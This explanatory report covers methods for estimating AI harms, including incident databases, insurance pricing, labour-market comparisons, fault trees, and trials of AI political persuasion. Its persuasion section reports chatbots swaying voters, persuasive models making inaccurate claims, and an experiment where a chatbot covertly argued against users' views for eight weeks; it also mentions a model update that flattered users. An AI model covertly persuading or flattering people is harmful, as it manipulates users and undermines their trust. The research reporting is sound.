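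Courts also see different harms from those journalists report. *Visible to the Court* (2026) compares opinions by US federal courts with entries in the AI Incident Database. Intellectual property accounts for 28.79% of the opinions and 0.20% of the incidents. Unfair discrimination and unequal performance between groups make up 14.88% of the incidents, while similar topics make up 4.69% of the opinions. This is unsurprising, because a publisher knows what it owns and can afford lawyers, whereas a job applicant may never find out that a program rejected them unfairly. Many disputes also end in private settlements, and a lawsuit's claims are only allegations until a court rules on them.

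A 2026 study combined records of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits. These totals don't give the share of incidents that end in court, because a lawsuit need not concern any of the listed incidents. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports that companies that deploy AI but don't develop it barely appear in the data so far. This may be because their losses are rare, but the losses may also take years to reach court, or the companies may settle them quietly.

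### Estimating what no list contains

Two incomplete lists can help an analyst estimate how many cases are on neither. Suppose one database has 300 incidents from a given year, a second has 200, and 60 incidents appear in both. Together they contain 440 different incidents. The first database caught 60 of the second's 200 entries, or 30%. If it also caught 30% of all incidents, the total is 300 / 0.3, or

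N = (300 × 200) / 60 = 1,000

About 560 incidents are therefore on neither list. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations, by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in the next. Because only 60 incidents are on both lists, chance alone gives the estimated total a 95% uncertainty interval of roughly 800 to 1,200.

The calculation assumes that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Databases that rely on the same newspapers break this assumption. Suppose 1,000 incidents occurred, but newspapers covered only 400 of them. The first database picks up 300 of those 400 and the second picks up 200. If they choose independently among the newspaper stories, the second will include half of the first's entries, an overlap of 150. The formula then gives

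N = (300 × 200) / 150 = 400

This is the number of incidents that newspapers covered. The other 600 had no chance of appearing on either list, so the overlap contains no information about them. The 1,000 in the first example may also include only incidents that reached the press, in which case the true total is higher by an unknown amount.

Lists that specialise in different harms cause the opposite error. Suppose there were 500 copyright disputes and 500 other incidents. A list of lawsuits includes 40% of the copyright disputes and 2% of the other incidents, while a press database includes 2% of the copyright disputes and 40% of the other incidents. Each list has 210 entries, but only eight incidents are on both, so the formula gives a total of about 5,500 instead of 1,000. Applying the formula to each kind of harm separately gives the correct number for each, 200 × 10 / 4 = 500.

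The estimate also depends on recognising when both databases describe the same event, which they may do in different words. An analyst who recognises only 30 of the 60 shared incidents would double the estimate to 2,000. A third list from an independent source, such as hospital records, can help show whether the first two overlap more than chance would explain. But no list will include harms that nobody notices. Trout and colleagues point out that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, often fail silently by producing plausible but wrong results.

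### Insurance claims

Insurers know how many customers they have, so they can calculate how often customers make claims. The cyber insurer Coalition drew on claims data from more than 110,000 policyholders for its *Risk Intelligence Briefing* (2026). If 55 of 110,000 policyholders claimed for deepfake fraud in a year, the rate would be 1 in 2,000. This rate would apply only to the kinds of company that buy this insurance and to losses that the policy covers.

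For most insurers, though, AI is hard to find in the claims. *Artificial intelligence: loss scenarios and claims developments*, published in November 2026 by the business insurer Allianz Commercial, sorts losses into four types. The table illustrates them with cases Hinton describes.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Direct: an AI system causes the harm | A truck crash victim alleges that a driver-assistance system missed a vehicle in its blind spot |
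| AI-related: AI is a major factor in a wider legal or management failure | Shareholders sue over "AI washing", or misleading statements about a company's AI |
| AI-accelerated: AI helps a criminal | A deepfake video call tricks an employee of the engineering firm Arup, which loses £20 million |
| AI-dependency: reliance on AI makes another event worse | An outage disables a retailer's AI forecasting and warehouse tools, and staff return to paper |

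The total depends on how many of these types an analyst includes, and only part of it is marginal risk. The FBI put Americans' losses from AI-related cybercrime at $893 million in 2025, but some of those criminals would have cheated the same victims with an ordinary email. The retailer's outage would also have caused some loss without AI.

Businesses rank AI second among their risks in Allianz's annual survey, up from tenth a year earlier. But on current claims data, AI would not be among the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers, according to *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (Gibson, 2026). Allianz attributes this to insurers filing AI losses under older headings, such as cyber or product liability, and to employees often using AI without recording it. In *AI Risk*, it describes what it can observe today as an early stage of a broader change. The head of its AI claims centre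 calls confirmed losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg." He may be right, but the same data would also be consistent with AI losses still being small, and Allianz could gain customers if businesses worry about AI.

The figures for the size of claims are rough. Allianz is following claims worth millions of euros. Hinton takes Allianz to mean that cases like the truck crash or an AI washing suit could each cost insurers about $100 million, while Gibson's wording suggests $100 million for the cases in total. The report's evidence for growth includes securities class actions related to AI, which rose from seven in 2023 to 16 in 2025, with 22 in the first eight months of 2026. But the first two figures come from Cornerstone Research and the third from a blog, The D&O Diary, so different definitions may explain some of the increase. Allianz and the blog also surveyed 250 industry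 professionals, 86% of whom expected AI claims to have a major impact on insurance for company directors.

Snape (2026) reports in *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds* that underwriters who insure lawyers against professional errors saw AI-related claims for the first time in 2026.

### From losses to a price

An insurer starts with the expected loss and adds charges for uncertainty, for losses that may arrive together, and for its own costs and profit. Trout and colleagues propose this formula for AI agents:

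premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation factor) / (1 − profit margin)

Suppose a company's agent handles 500,000 tasks a year, 1 in 100,000 tasks leads to a claim, and the average claim costs $20,000. The expected annual loss is 5 × $20,000 = $100,000. Good safeguards reduce this to $80,000 (a system factor of 0.8). The company works in finance, where errors cost more, so a sector factor of 1.5 raises it to $120,000. A 25% charge for losses that may occur together brings it to $150,000. With a profit margin of 10% of the premium, the premium is about $167,000.

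The system factor lowers premiums for safer systems. Nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% after engineering inspections, and cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25% for good security.

Insurers have few past AI claims to work from. Trout and colleagues suggest estimating severity from similar losses that did not involve AI, such as those caused by a human adviser's mistakes, and probability from tests of the particular system. Tests describe the current system, while claims from two years ago may concern one that no longer exists. But tests measure failures, and a failure that costs somebody money leads to a claim only if the victim notices it and demands payment. Researchers are also wary of borrowing rates from other technologies. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, a 2026 paper on pricing AI agents' risks, matches 10,036 of 10,037 public cyber incidents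 to kinds of loss in its framework, but uses them only to check that the framework covers the right kinds, not to estimate how often agents will cause claims.

### When losses arrive together

The accumulation factor can outweigh everything else in the formula. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. The expected total loss is 1,000 × 0.01 × $1 million = $10 million, whether the losses are independent or all the companies rely on one AI model and a single fault would hit them all.

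| | Independent losses | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total in a year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Chance of a year without losses | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance of losing $1 billion | practically zero | 1% |
| Standard deviation of the total | $3.1 million | $99.5 million |
| Money needed to pay all claims in 199 years out of 200 | $19 million | $1 billion |

Suppose the insurer collects $10 million for expected losses, must be able to pay all claims in 199 years out of 200, and pays investors 8% a year for any further money it keeps in reserve. With independent losses, it needs another $9 million, which costs $720,000 a year, or $720 per policyholder. That makes the price $10,720 before other costs. With a shared model, it needs another $990 million, which costs $79.2 million a year, or $79,200 per policyholder, and the price rises to $89,200. Few companies would pay that much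 to insure against a 1% chance of losing $1 million.

Adding customers makes an insurer's total losses more predictable relative to its premiums only if the customers' losses are independent. With four times as many customers, the expected total then quadruples but the standard deviation only doubles. If the customers share an AI model and their losses all occur together, the standard deviation quadruples too.

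Uncertainty about the 1% chance has a similar effect, because an error in it applies to every policy. Suppose losses are independent, but the insurer thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%. The expected total is still $10 million, but the standard deviation rises from $3.1 million to $5.9 million. The insurer could remove this extra uncertainty with better data, but not by adding customers.

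Real insurers fall somewhere between the two columns. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply over 80% of the market for AI models that businesses build on, according to Trout and colleagues. If the 1,000 policyholders were split equally among three models that failed independently, a single failure would cost $333 million instead of $1 billion, but the chance of at least one failure in a year would rise to about 3%. The insurance broker WTW warns that one AI failure could cause losses for thousands of policyholders and under several types of policy at once, according to Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers*.

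However, many developers keep a second provider's model ready as a backup, and companies patch faults quickly, which may limit simultaneous losses. In 2025, OpenAI released an update that made one of its models flatter users, then reversed it about a week later. Trout and colleagues judge that the risk of simultaneous losses is low or manageable for now, but they expect it to grow.

### The market in 2026

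Most insurance for AI losses still comes from policies that were not written to cover them. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that do not mention AI. *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, a September 2026 RAND report by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson, divides insurers into those that cover AI, those that exclude it and those that remain silent. Most are silent, as Hinton (2026) explains in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*. The RAND researchers used regulatory filings to identify the insurers that exclude AI, and inferred the silent group by elimination.

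More insurers are seeking to exclude AI risks from their policies. The Decoder reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked US regulators for permission to do so, and that WR Berkley's proposed exclusion would apply to any claim involving any use of AI. Standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies became available in January 2026. Regulators have approved over 80% of such exclusion forms.

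Companies can buy specialist policies that explicitly cover AI-related losses such as invented answers, data leaks and copyright infringement, with limits of up to $50 million. Coalition announced in December 2025 that its cyber policies would cover reputational harm from deepfakes, according to IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*. The Geneva Association, an insurance research body, found signs that firms that use generative AI heavily or have already had serious incidents are the most interested in insurance. If insurers can't tell these customers from safer ones, they must charge everyone more, and the safer ones may leave. Swift (2026), in *Large losses likely before AI becomes stand-alone insurance class*, expects existing policies to absorb a few large losses before insurers treat AI as a separate class.

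Allen (2026) argues in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), that this withdrawal slows the use of AI. He points to a lack of data on the frequency and size of losses, and proposes an incident database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. Better data would reduce the charge for uncertainty. It would help less with the risk from shared models, because an insurer that knew the chance of a common failure was exactly 1% would still need the $1 billion. Trout and colleagues doubt that voluntary reporting would be enough, since companies have little reason to publicise near misses.

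Private insurers may be unable to cover the largest risks. Anthropic warned in its share offering documents that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of the insurance market (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). The company also disclosed that its insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which was 30 times the highest limit on the specialist policies. The warning is evidence about how much cover exists, but it does not show that a catastrophe is likely, because companies use such documents to tell investors about anything that could go badly wrong.

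The same caution applies to prices and exclusions. In the shared-model example, someone who mistook the $89,200 premium for the expected loss would overestimate that loss almost ninefold. An insurer may refuse to sell coverage because it believes losses are frequent, because it doesn't know how frequent they are, or because it fears they will all occur at once. Premiums also leave out harms for which nobody can sue, such as a general loss of trust in the news.

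### Pricing disasters that have not happened

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers began to exclude terrorism, and without cover, builders halted major projects and airlines grounded aircraft. The US government then created the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, under which it shares the largest losses with insurers. Under the programme, the Federal Insurance Office gives insurers a hypothetical attack each year and has them calculate their losses. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes that the government run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

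An AI version might specify that a fault in a widely used model stops its customers from processing payments for three days. Each insurer would search its policies for affected customers, apply the limits and exclusions, and report how much it would pay. The government would learn the total payout, whether any insurer would fail, and how much of the damage was uninsured. Trout and colleagues similarly suggest that the office choose an attack involving AI for its existing exercise.

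Such an exercise estimates only the severity of a scenario, although Carpenter speaks of pricing. An insurer that would lose $2 billion also needs to know how often to expect the event. Its expected loss is $100 million a year if the event happens once in 20 years, but $1 million a year if it happens once in 2,000. Even without a probability, the $2 billion estimate shows that an insurer with only $1 billion could not cover the loss.

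Insured losses can also be a poor guide to harm. Trout and colleagues put the economic cost of the 2001 attacks at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, of which loss of life and property made up $56 billion. Policy exclusions widen the gap between insured losses and total harm. Suppose the payment failure does $20 billion of damage and existing policies would cover $8 billion. If insurers then exclude AI and cover only $1 billion, the reported loss falls by seven eighths even though the damage is the same. The office could guard against this by asking for policyholders' total losses as well as their insured losses.

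Insurers may not be able to answer the questions, because many don't know which AI models their customers use. Trout and colleagues say that nobody systematically tracks how many AI agents depend on the same few providers. By contrast, insurers can work out which insured buildings a bomb would damage, because they know every address. The first results for AI would therefore be unreliable, but starting would still be worthwhile because insurers would have to begin collecting the missing information.

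Each exercise is also limited by its scenario. One about payment systems reveals little about a biological attack or a failure that nobody has thought of. Insurers that buy their estimates from the same modelling firm may also agree and all be wrong. Running several scenarios and publishing the assumptions would help outsiders find such errors. The government could also collect these estimates without promising to pay for AI disasters. Trout and colleagues regard the terrorism programme's financial support as a subsidy and cite evidence that it has encouraged carelessness, but this objection does not apply to the annual exercise.

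## Estimating effects spread across a population

Incident reports and insurance claims record losses that someone has traced to an event, but many losses can't be traced to one. A graduate who applies for 50 jobs and gets none can't tell whether employers gave the work to AI, stopped hiring because of high interest rates or preferred other applicants. Nobody can count such cases individually, but researchers can estimate their number by comparing what happened with what would have happened without AI. Researchers can't observe this second outcome, called the counterfactual, so they have to estimate it from the outcomes of a comparison group.

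### Trials and comparisons over time

In a randomized trial, researchers randomly assign people to use an AI system or not. With enough participants, the two groups are similar on average in age, income, opinions and everything else, so researchers can attribute any large later difference to the system. This assumes that the groups don't influence each other and that people dropping out doesn't make the groups differ. The result also applies only to the conditions of the trial, which may differ from ordinary life.

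Researchers compare more exposed and less exposed groups before and after AI spread, because they can't order half of a country's employers to give up AI. This method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose employment falls from 100,000 to 95,000 in jobs that AI can do and grows from 200,000 to 210,000 in other jobs. The changes are −5% and +5%, so the estimated effect is −10 percentage points.

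This calculation assumes that without AI, both kinds of job would have grown by 5%. Researchers can check whether the two moved together in earlier years, but not whether they would have continued to do so. The calculation also assumes that AI didn't affect the other jobs. If people who can't find an exposed job take one of the others instead, employment in those jobs rises and the calculation exaggerates the loss.

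### Paired-application audits

Unequal treatment is easier to test for because an auditor can create the comparison. For example, the auditor can send a hiring program pairs of applications that are identical except for one detail, such as a name that suggests a man or a woman. Here are invented results for 1,000 pairs.

| Whom the program invites to an interview | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both | 300 |
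| Only the man | 80 |
| Only the woman | 50 |
| Neither | 570 |

The program invites 38% of the men and 35% of the women, a gap of 3 percentage points with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 5.2. If the auditor had sent 2,000 unrelated applications and found the same gap, the interval would run from −1.2 to 7.2, because differences between the applications would add noise.

If 100,000 women apply in a year, a 3-point gap means 3,000 fewer invitations than men with the same applications would get. The program's marginal effect depends on what it replaced. If human recruiters who see the same pairs favour men by 5 points, the program has reduced the gap by 2 points.

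A name can suggest age or social class as well as the trait being tested, so auditors need several names for each group. The applications must also resemble real ones. Even then, pairs that differ only in name can't reveal every way a program can disadvantage a group. A program that marks down career breaks would score both applications in a pair the same, but it would reject more women than men if more women take breaks to raise children.

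### The share of cases attributable to an exposure

Once researchers know how much an exposure raises a risk, they can estimate its share of all cases in a population:

attributable share = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

Here p is the share of the population exposed, and RR is the risk ratio, which is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among unexposed people. If 20% of people are exposed and the risk ratio is 1.5, the share is

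0.2 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.1 / 1.1 = 9.1%

To see where the formula comes from, suppose 20% of a million people use a companion chatbot, and users are 1.5 times as likely as others to develop depression in a year.

| | People | Risk | Cases | Cases at the unexposed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 200,000 | 1.5% | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Others | 800,000 | 1% | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| **Total** | **1,000,000** | **1.1%** | **11,000** | **10,000** |

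The chatbot accounts for 1,000 of the 11,000 cases, or 9.1%. Nobody can tell which of the 3,000 depressed users make up the extra 1,000. The 1,000 is also a net figure, so the table would look the same if the chatbot had caused 1,500 cases and prevented 500.

The formula works only if the exposure causes the whole difference in risk. Lonely people may be more likely both to use a companion chatbot and to become depressed. Suppose 1.25% of the users would have become depressed without the chatbot. The chatbot then accounts for 500 cases, or 4.5% of the total, and the true risk ratio is 1.5/1.25 = 1.2. Putting 1.2 into the formula still gives the wrong answer, 3.8%, because the formula is correct only if users and others would have had the same risk without the chatbot. When those risks differ, multiplying the users' share of all cases by (RR − 1)/RR gives the correct figure, 3,000/11,000 ×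 0.2/1.2 = 4.5%.

### Political persuasion

Randomized trials have produced good evidence that AI can change political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set, three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, then discussed it with one of 19 language models, which tried to move them towards a chosen side. The statements covered 707 issues, including healthcare and immigration, and a typical conversation lasted nine minutes.

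A conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points on average compared with a control group. The researchers estimate that a model using the most persuasive combination of training and instructions would move them by 15.9 points, although about 30% of its factual claims would be inaccurate. In one experiment, 36% to 42% of the effect of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained a month later.

A shift of 9.4 points in average agreement could come from everyone moving a little without crossing the midpoint, so it doesn't mean that 9.4% of people changed sides. Effects on the choice between candidates are also smaller. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), chatbots argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 US election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that more than 2,300 people took part and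 that their preferences moved by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, with about a third of the effect left after a month. For comparison, it puts the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

Lin and colleagues also asked participants how they would vote if the election were held that day. The share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after a conversation with the pro-Harris chatbot, and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 points after one with the pro-Trump chatbot. In Canada, the corresponding increases were 5.0 points for Mark Carney's party and, when the chatbot could use facts and evidence, 7.2 points for Pierre Poilievre's.

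The lasting effect on votes is less certain. A month after the US conversations, people who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were still 3.0 points more likely to choose Harris than people who had talked to the pro-Trump one. But the estimated difference between the two groups in choosing Trump was zero, with an interval from −2.6 to 2.6 points.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) covers 18,978 conversations and compares AI with elite debaters, including four world champions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) finds sizable effects on political behaviour as well as on opinions, which weakens the objection that people merely tell researchers they were persuaded.

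#### From a trial to an election

A trial guarantees that every participant in the treatment group has the conversation. To estimate votes, an analyst also needs to know how many voters would have one, and how much of the effect would last:

votes gained = voters × share who have the conversation × shift in vote choice × share of the shift that lasts

Suppose an election has 10 million voters, 3% of them have a persuasive conversation with AI, the conversation shifts vote choice by 2 percentage points, and a third of that shift lasts until election day. The favoured candidate gains 10,000,000 × 0.03 × 0.02 × 1/3 = 2,000 votes. Applying the 2 points to every voter would give 200,000. If the other side's chatbots are equally persuasive and reach as many people, the net gain could be zero.

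In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured how the effect of AI persuasion differs between a trial and ordinary use. They built a chatbot with features such as web search and voice, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

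| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| 95% interval for the vote | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

Hidden persuasion had little effect partly because it seldom happened. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Politics comes up even less often. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which elections or voting came up in 0.51% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026.

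How rarely people encountered the argument explains only part of the gap between hidden and open persuasion. Being in the hidden-persuasion group raised the chance of encountering the assigned argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on people who encountered the argument because they were in that group. That is still a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, probably because a passing remark is weaker than a sustained argument. The hidden messages had a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversations.

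The timing of the measurements also favoured the open conversation, because participants gave their opinions immediately afterwards. If its effect faded to 40% of its initial size after a month, as in the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, it would then be about 0.14 standard deviations, or four times the effect of hidden persuasion.

The field experiment is the better guide to what a company could achieve by secretly changing a chatbot's instructions, but a real attempt might achieve less, because the researchers paid people to use the chatbot and chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views. It might achieve more if the company trained its model to persuade or had it argue more forcefully, although users noticed even the restrained version and were less willing to keep using it. An analyst also can't apply the 1-point shift directly to an election, because the chatbot argued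 against each person's own view, whereas a company that favoured one side would be trying to convert only the other side's supporters.

Campaigns can instead pay to bring voters into open conversations. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) includes that cost in its simulations and estimates $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. A saving of 26% to 52% would be useful to a campaign, but it is much smaller than the effects in trials suggest.

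### Young workers in exposed jobs

Evidence on employment relies on comparisons over time. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, use records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month. They rank occupations by how much of the work language models could help with or do, and divide them into five groups. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore

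1 − 0.89/1.10 = 19%

below the level it would have reached by keeping pace. The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by 6%, so there is no sign of widespread job losses.

Employment of young people fell mainly because firms hired fewer of them, not because firms dismissed more. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks. Where people mostly use it to assist their own work, employment is flat or rising. This pattern fits an effect of AI better than a general slowdown, but the paper presents its results as descriptive rather than as estimates of what AI caused.

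The 19% figure is also not the share of young people who lost work. For every 100 young workers in the sample in November 2022, about 57 had exposed jobs and 43 had others. By June 2026, there were about 51 in exposed jobs and 47 in others, a total of 98. How many jobs are missing depends on how many there would have been otherwise.

| Assumed employment without AI | Young workers employed | Shortfall |
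|---|---|---|
| Exposed jobs grow by 10%, like the less exposed ones | 110 | 12 |
| Young employment grows by 6%, like the whole sample | 106 | 8 |
| Young employment stays the same | 100 | 2 |

The shortfall of 12 is too high if some young people took less exposed jobs because they couldn't find exposed ones, since they are counted in the 10% growth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no meaningful change in how often workers switch between the groups, but this doesn't include graduates who took a less exposed job as their first.

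#### Why the estimates differ

Estimates from other data and methods range from almost no effect to one as large as in the payroll records. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) uses public data from official employment records (the Quarterly Workforce Indicators) and a monthly household survey (the Current Population Survey). It subtracts the change among older workers from the change among young ones. The table converts these logarithmic results to percentages. The payroll and American Community Survey rows give the gap in growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, in percentage points.

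| Data and method | Relative change for young workers |
|---|---|
| ADP payrolls, 2022 to 2026 | −18 points |
| The same, adjusted for education | −9 points |
| ADP payrolls, 2022 to 2024 | −13 points |
| American Community Survey, 2022 to 2024 | −2 points |
| Official employment records, to the end of 2025 | −16% |
| Monthly household survey, national totals | −12% |
| Monthly household survey, every cell counted equally | −2% |

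Adjusting for education halves the payroll estimate. Occupations more exposed to AI employ more graduates, so if the pandemic damaged graduates' skills or job prospects, the adjustment removes an effect that AI didn't cause. But it removes part of AI's effect if AI replaces the kind of knowledge people learn at university. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the adjusted and unadjusted estimates as the ends of a range. The adjusted estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from roughly −20 to +1.

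Estimates also depend on which workers are sampled. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and people in exposed occupations. Over the same two years, the American Community Survey, a large government survey, gives an interval from −5.5 to +1.1 points, which excludes the payroll figure of −13. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers Has Widened* (2026), the payroll researchers' summary of their results, attributes the discrepancy mostly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to revised population weights in the survey.

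The two results from the monthly household survey weight occupations differently. National totals give large occupations more weight. The other method counts each combination of occupation, state and month equally, so a handful of archivists in Wyoming counts as much as all the software developers in California. The national figure is more useful to a government estimating total harm, but the near-zero result from equal weighting suggests that the decline in the national totals may not be typical of exposed occupations.

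The starting date can create an effect that isn't there. Suppose the pandemic reduced employment of young workers from 100 to 80 in less exposed jobs and from 100 to 95 in exposed jobs, and both later returned to 100. Measured from the low point, employment grew by 25% in less exposed jobs and 5% in exposed ones, so exposed jobs seem to have fallen 16% behind. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), since updated with data for early 2026, excludes comparisons with this problem and still finds a decline for young workers after generative AI reached workplaces. The decline is largest in periods ending in 2026.

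The payroll data support the same conclusion. The position of young workers in exposed occupations, relative to young workers in other occupations, rose by 13 points early in the pandemic and then fell by about 30, ending about 17 points below where it started. Adjusting for occupations' sensitivity to interest rates hardly changes the result.

Meng and Chen raise a more serious challenge. They applied today's exposure ranking to the periods around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009 and found relative employment declines for young workers of 15% and 18%, close to the recent 16%. So the same pattern can arise without generative AI. However, employment of older workers in exposed industries fell in those recessions, while this time it appears to have risen slightly, though the rise is within the margin of error.

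Comparing hiring at firms with and without AI gives mixed results and may not isolate AI's effect. Meng and Chen cite one study that finds slower hiring of junior staff in adopting firms, another that links use of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, with more hiring of junior software engineers, and a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard that finds no decline for early-career workers specific to adopting firms. Firms choose whether to adopt AI, and a growing firm may be more likely both to buy it and to hire. Some firms may also stop hiring because they expect to use AI later, and the comparison would count them as non-adopters.

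Most of these sources show young Americans in exposed jobs falling behind. The size of the decline is uncertain, and how much of it AI caused is even less certain. An analyst who needs an estimate of AI's effect should use a range that includes zero rather than the 19%.

### Effects that comparisons miss

Persuasion and hiring are among the easier diffuse harms to study, because researchers can survey opinions and count jobs. The *Singapore Consensus* calls assessing societal impacts a central but very challenging goal of risk assessment. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, by Murray, Barrett and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI (2025), does not claim that its method for estimating the risk of misuse covers "more diffuse risks that rely on cascading effects over time", such as labour market disruption.

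Some effects build too slowly for a short study to detect. Suppose a firm hires 40 trainees a year and promotes a quarter of them to senior jobs after eight years. If it starts hiring only 20 a year, a three-year study will find 60 fewer trainees hired, but the shortage of senior staff will begin only after eight years. Slow effects are also hard to distinguish from chance. If AI reduces employment by a further half a percentage point each year, and the estimate has a standard error of 2 points, the decline will take about eight years to become statistically significant.

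Other effects feed back on themselves. Suppose a company retrains its hiring program every year on the people it hired, and each round reduces women's chances relative to men's by 5%. An audit after the first round would find a 5% disadvantage. After ten rounds, women's relative chances would be 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60 of what they were, a 40% disadvantage. Annual audits would reveal the trend, but a single audit before release would not.

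Comparing users of a system with non-users can underestimate its harm if the system also affects non-users. Suppose a chatbot shifts its users' opinions by 3 points, and users pass its arguments on to friends, which shifts non-users' opinions by 2 points. A trial comparing the two groups would show an effect of 1 point. If half the population uses the chatbot, an analyst using that result would estimate an average shift of 0.5 points, but the true average would be 2.5.

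Researchers can reduce this problem by randomizing whole towns instead of individuals, so that most friends are in the same group. This makes estimates less precise, because people in the same town resemble one another. With 50 participants in each of 20 towns and a correlation of 0.05 within towns, 1,000 people provide about as much information as 290 independent ones. Randomizing by town also doesn't help with effects that cross town borders, such as a change in national news coverage.

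Once AI affects everybody, researchers have no unexposed group to use as a comparison. They can still use differences in timing, such as when a product reaches one country six months before another, but this captures only effects that appear within those six months. To estimate slower effects, they have to model how the economy or public opinion would have developed without AI, and the result depends on the model's assumptions.

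## Modelling harms that have little or no record

Researchers can count incidents or compare groups only after a harm has happened often enough to measure. For a rarer or newer harm, an analyst can split the path to it into steps and estimate each one. For example, there may be no record of a new kind of AI-assisted fraud, but companies may know how often they approve false payment requests, and banks may know how many such payments they stop. The scenario becomes a risk model once the analyst can combine numbers for its steps and losses.

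An impact map might link fraudsters' misuse of language models to losses at companies that have never used one. To turn that link into a risk model, the analyst first works out what has to happen before a company loses money.

### Fault trees and event trees

An analyst who draws a fault tree starts with the harm and works backward to its possible causes. Suppose a company loses money to a fraudster only if three things happen: a false request reaches its payments department, the company approves the payment, and the bank fails to stop it. Engineers call this an AND gate, because the harm needs every step. The probability of the harm is the product of the step probabilities:

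P(all k steps) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k

An analyst must estimate each probability after the first by assuming that the earlier steps have happened. Paté-Cornell writes the rule for two events as p(A and B) = p(A) × p(B given A). If half of all false requests reach the payments department and companies approve 20% of those, they approve 10% of all requests. An analyst who entered 10% for the approval step would exclude the undelivered half twice.

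An OR gate covers a step that can happen in several ways, any one of which is enough. If the ways are independent,

P(at least one of m ways) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_m)

Suppose a fraudulent request has a 15% chance of fooling an employee and a 6% chance of passing through an automated approval system. The chance of approval is 1 − 0.85 × 0.94 = 0.201, or about 20%. Adding the two chances would give 21%, because it double-counts requests that would succeed by both routes. Murray and colleagues also use a CHOICE gate, for attackers who can try only one route. If attackers picked each route half the time, the chance of approval would be 10.5%.

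In an event tree, the analyst starts with a cause and follows it forward. For a nuclear plant, Paté-Cornell describes starting with an event such as a pipe rupture and assessing the state of the plant afterwards. The consequences then depend on how much radioactive material escapes, the weather and how many people are within reach. For fraud, the starting event is an attempt. If it has three steps, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, it can end in four ways.

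| How an attempt ends | Probability | Out of 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The request never reaches the payments department | 0.5 | 5,000 |
| The company refuses to pay | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 4,000 |
| The company approves, but the bank stops the payment | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.06 | 600 |
| The fraudster gets the money | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.04 | 400 |

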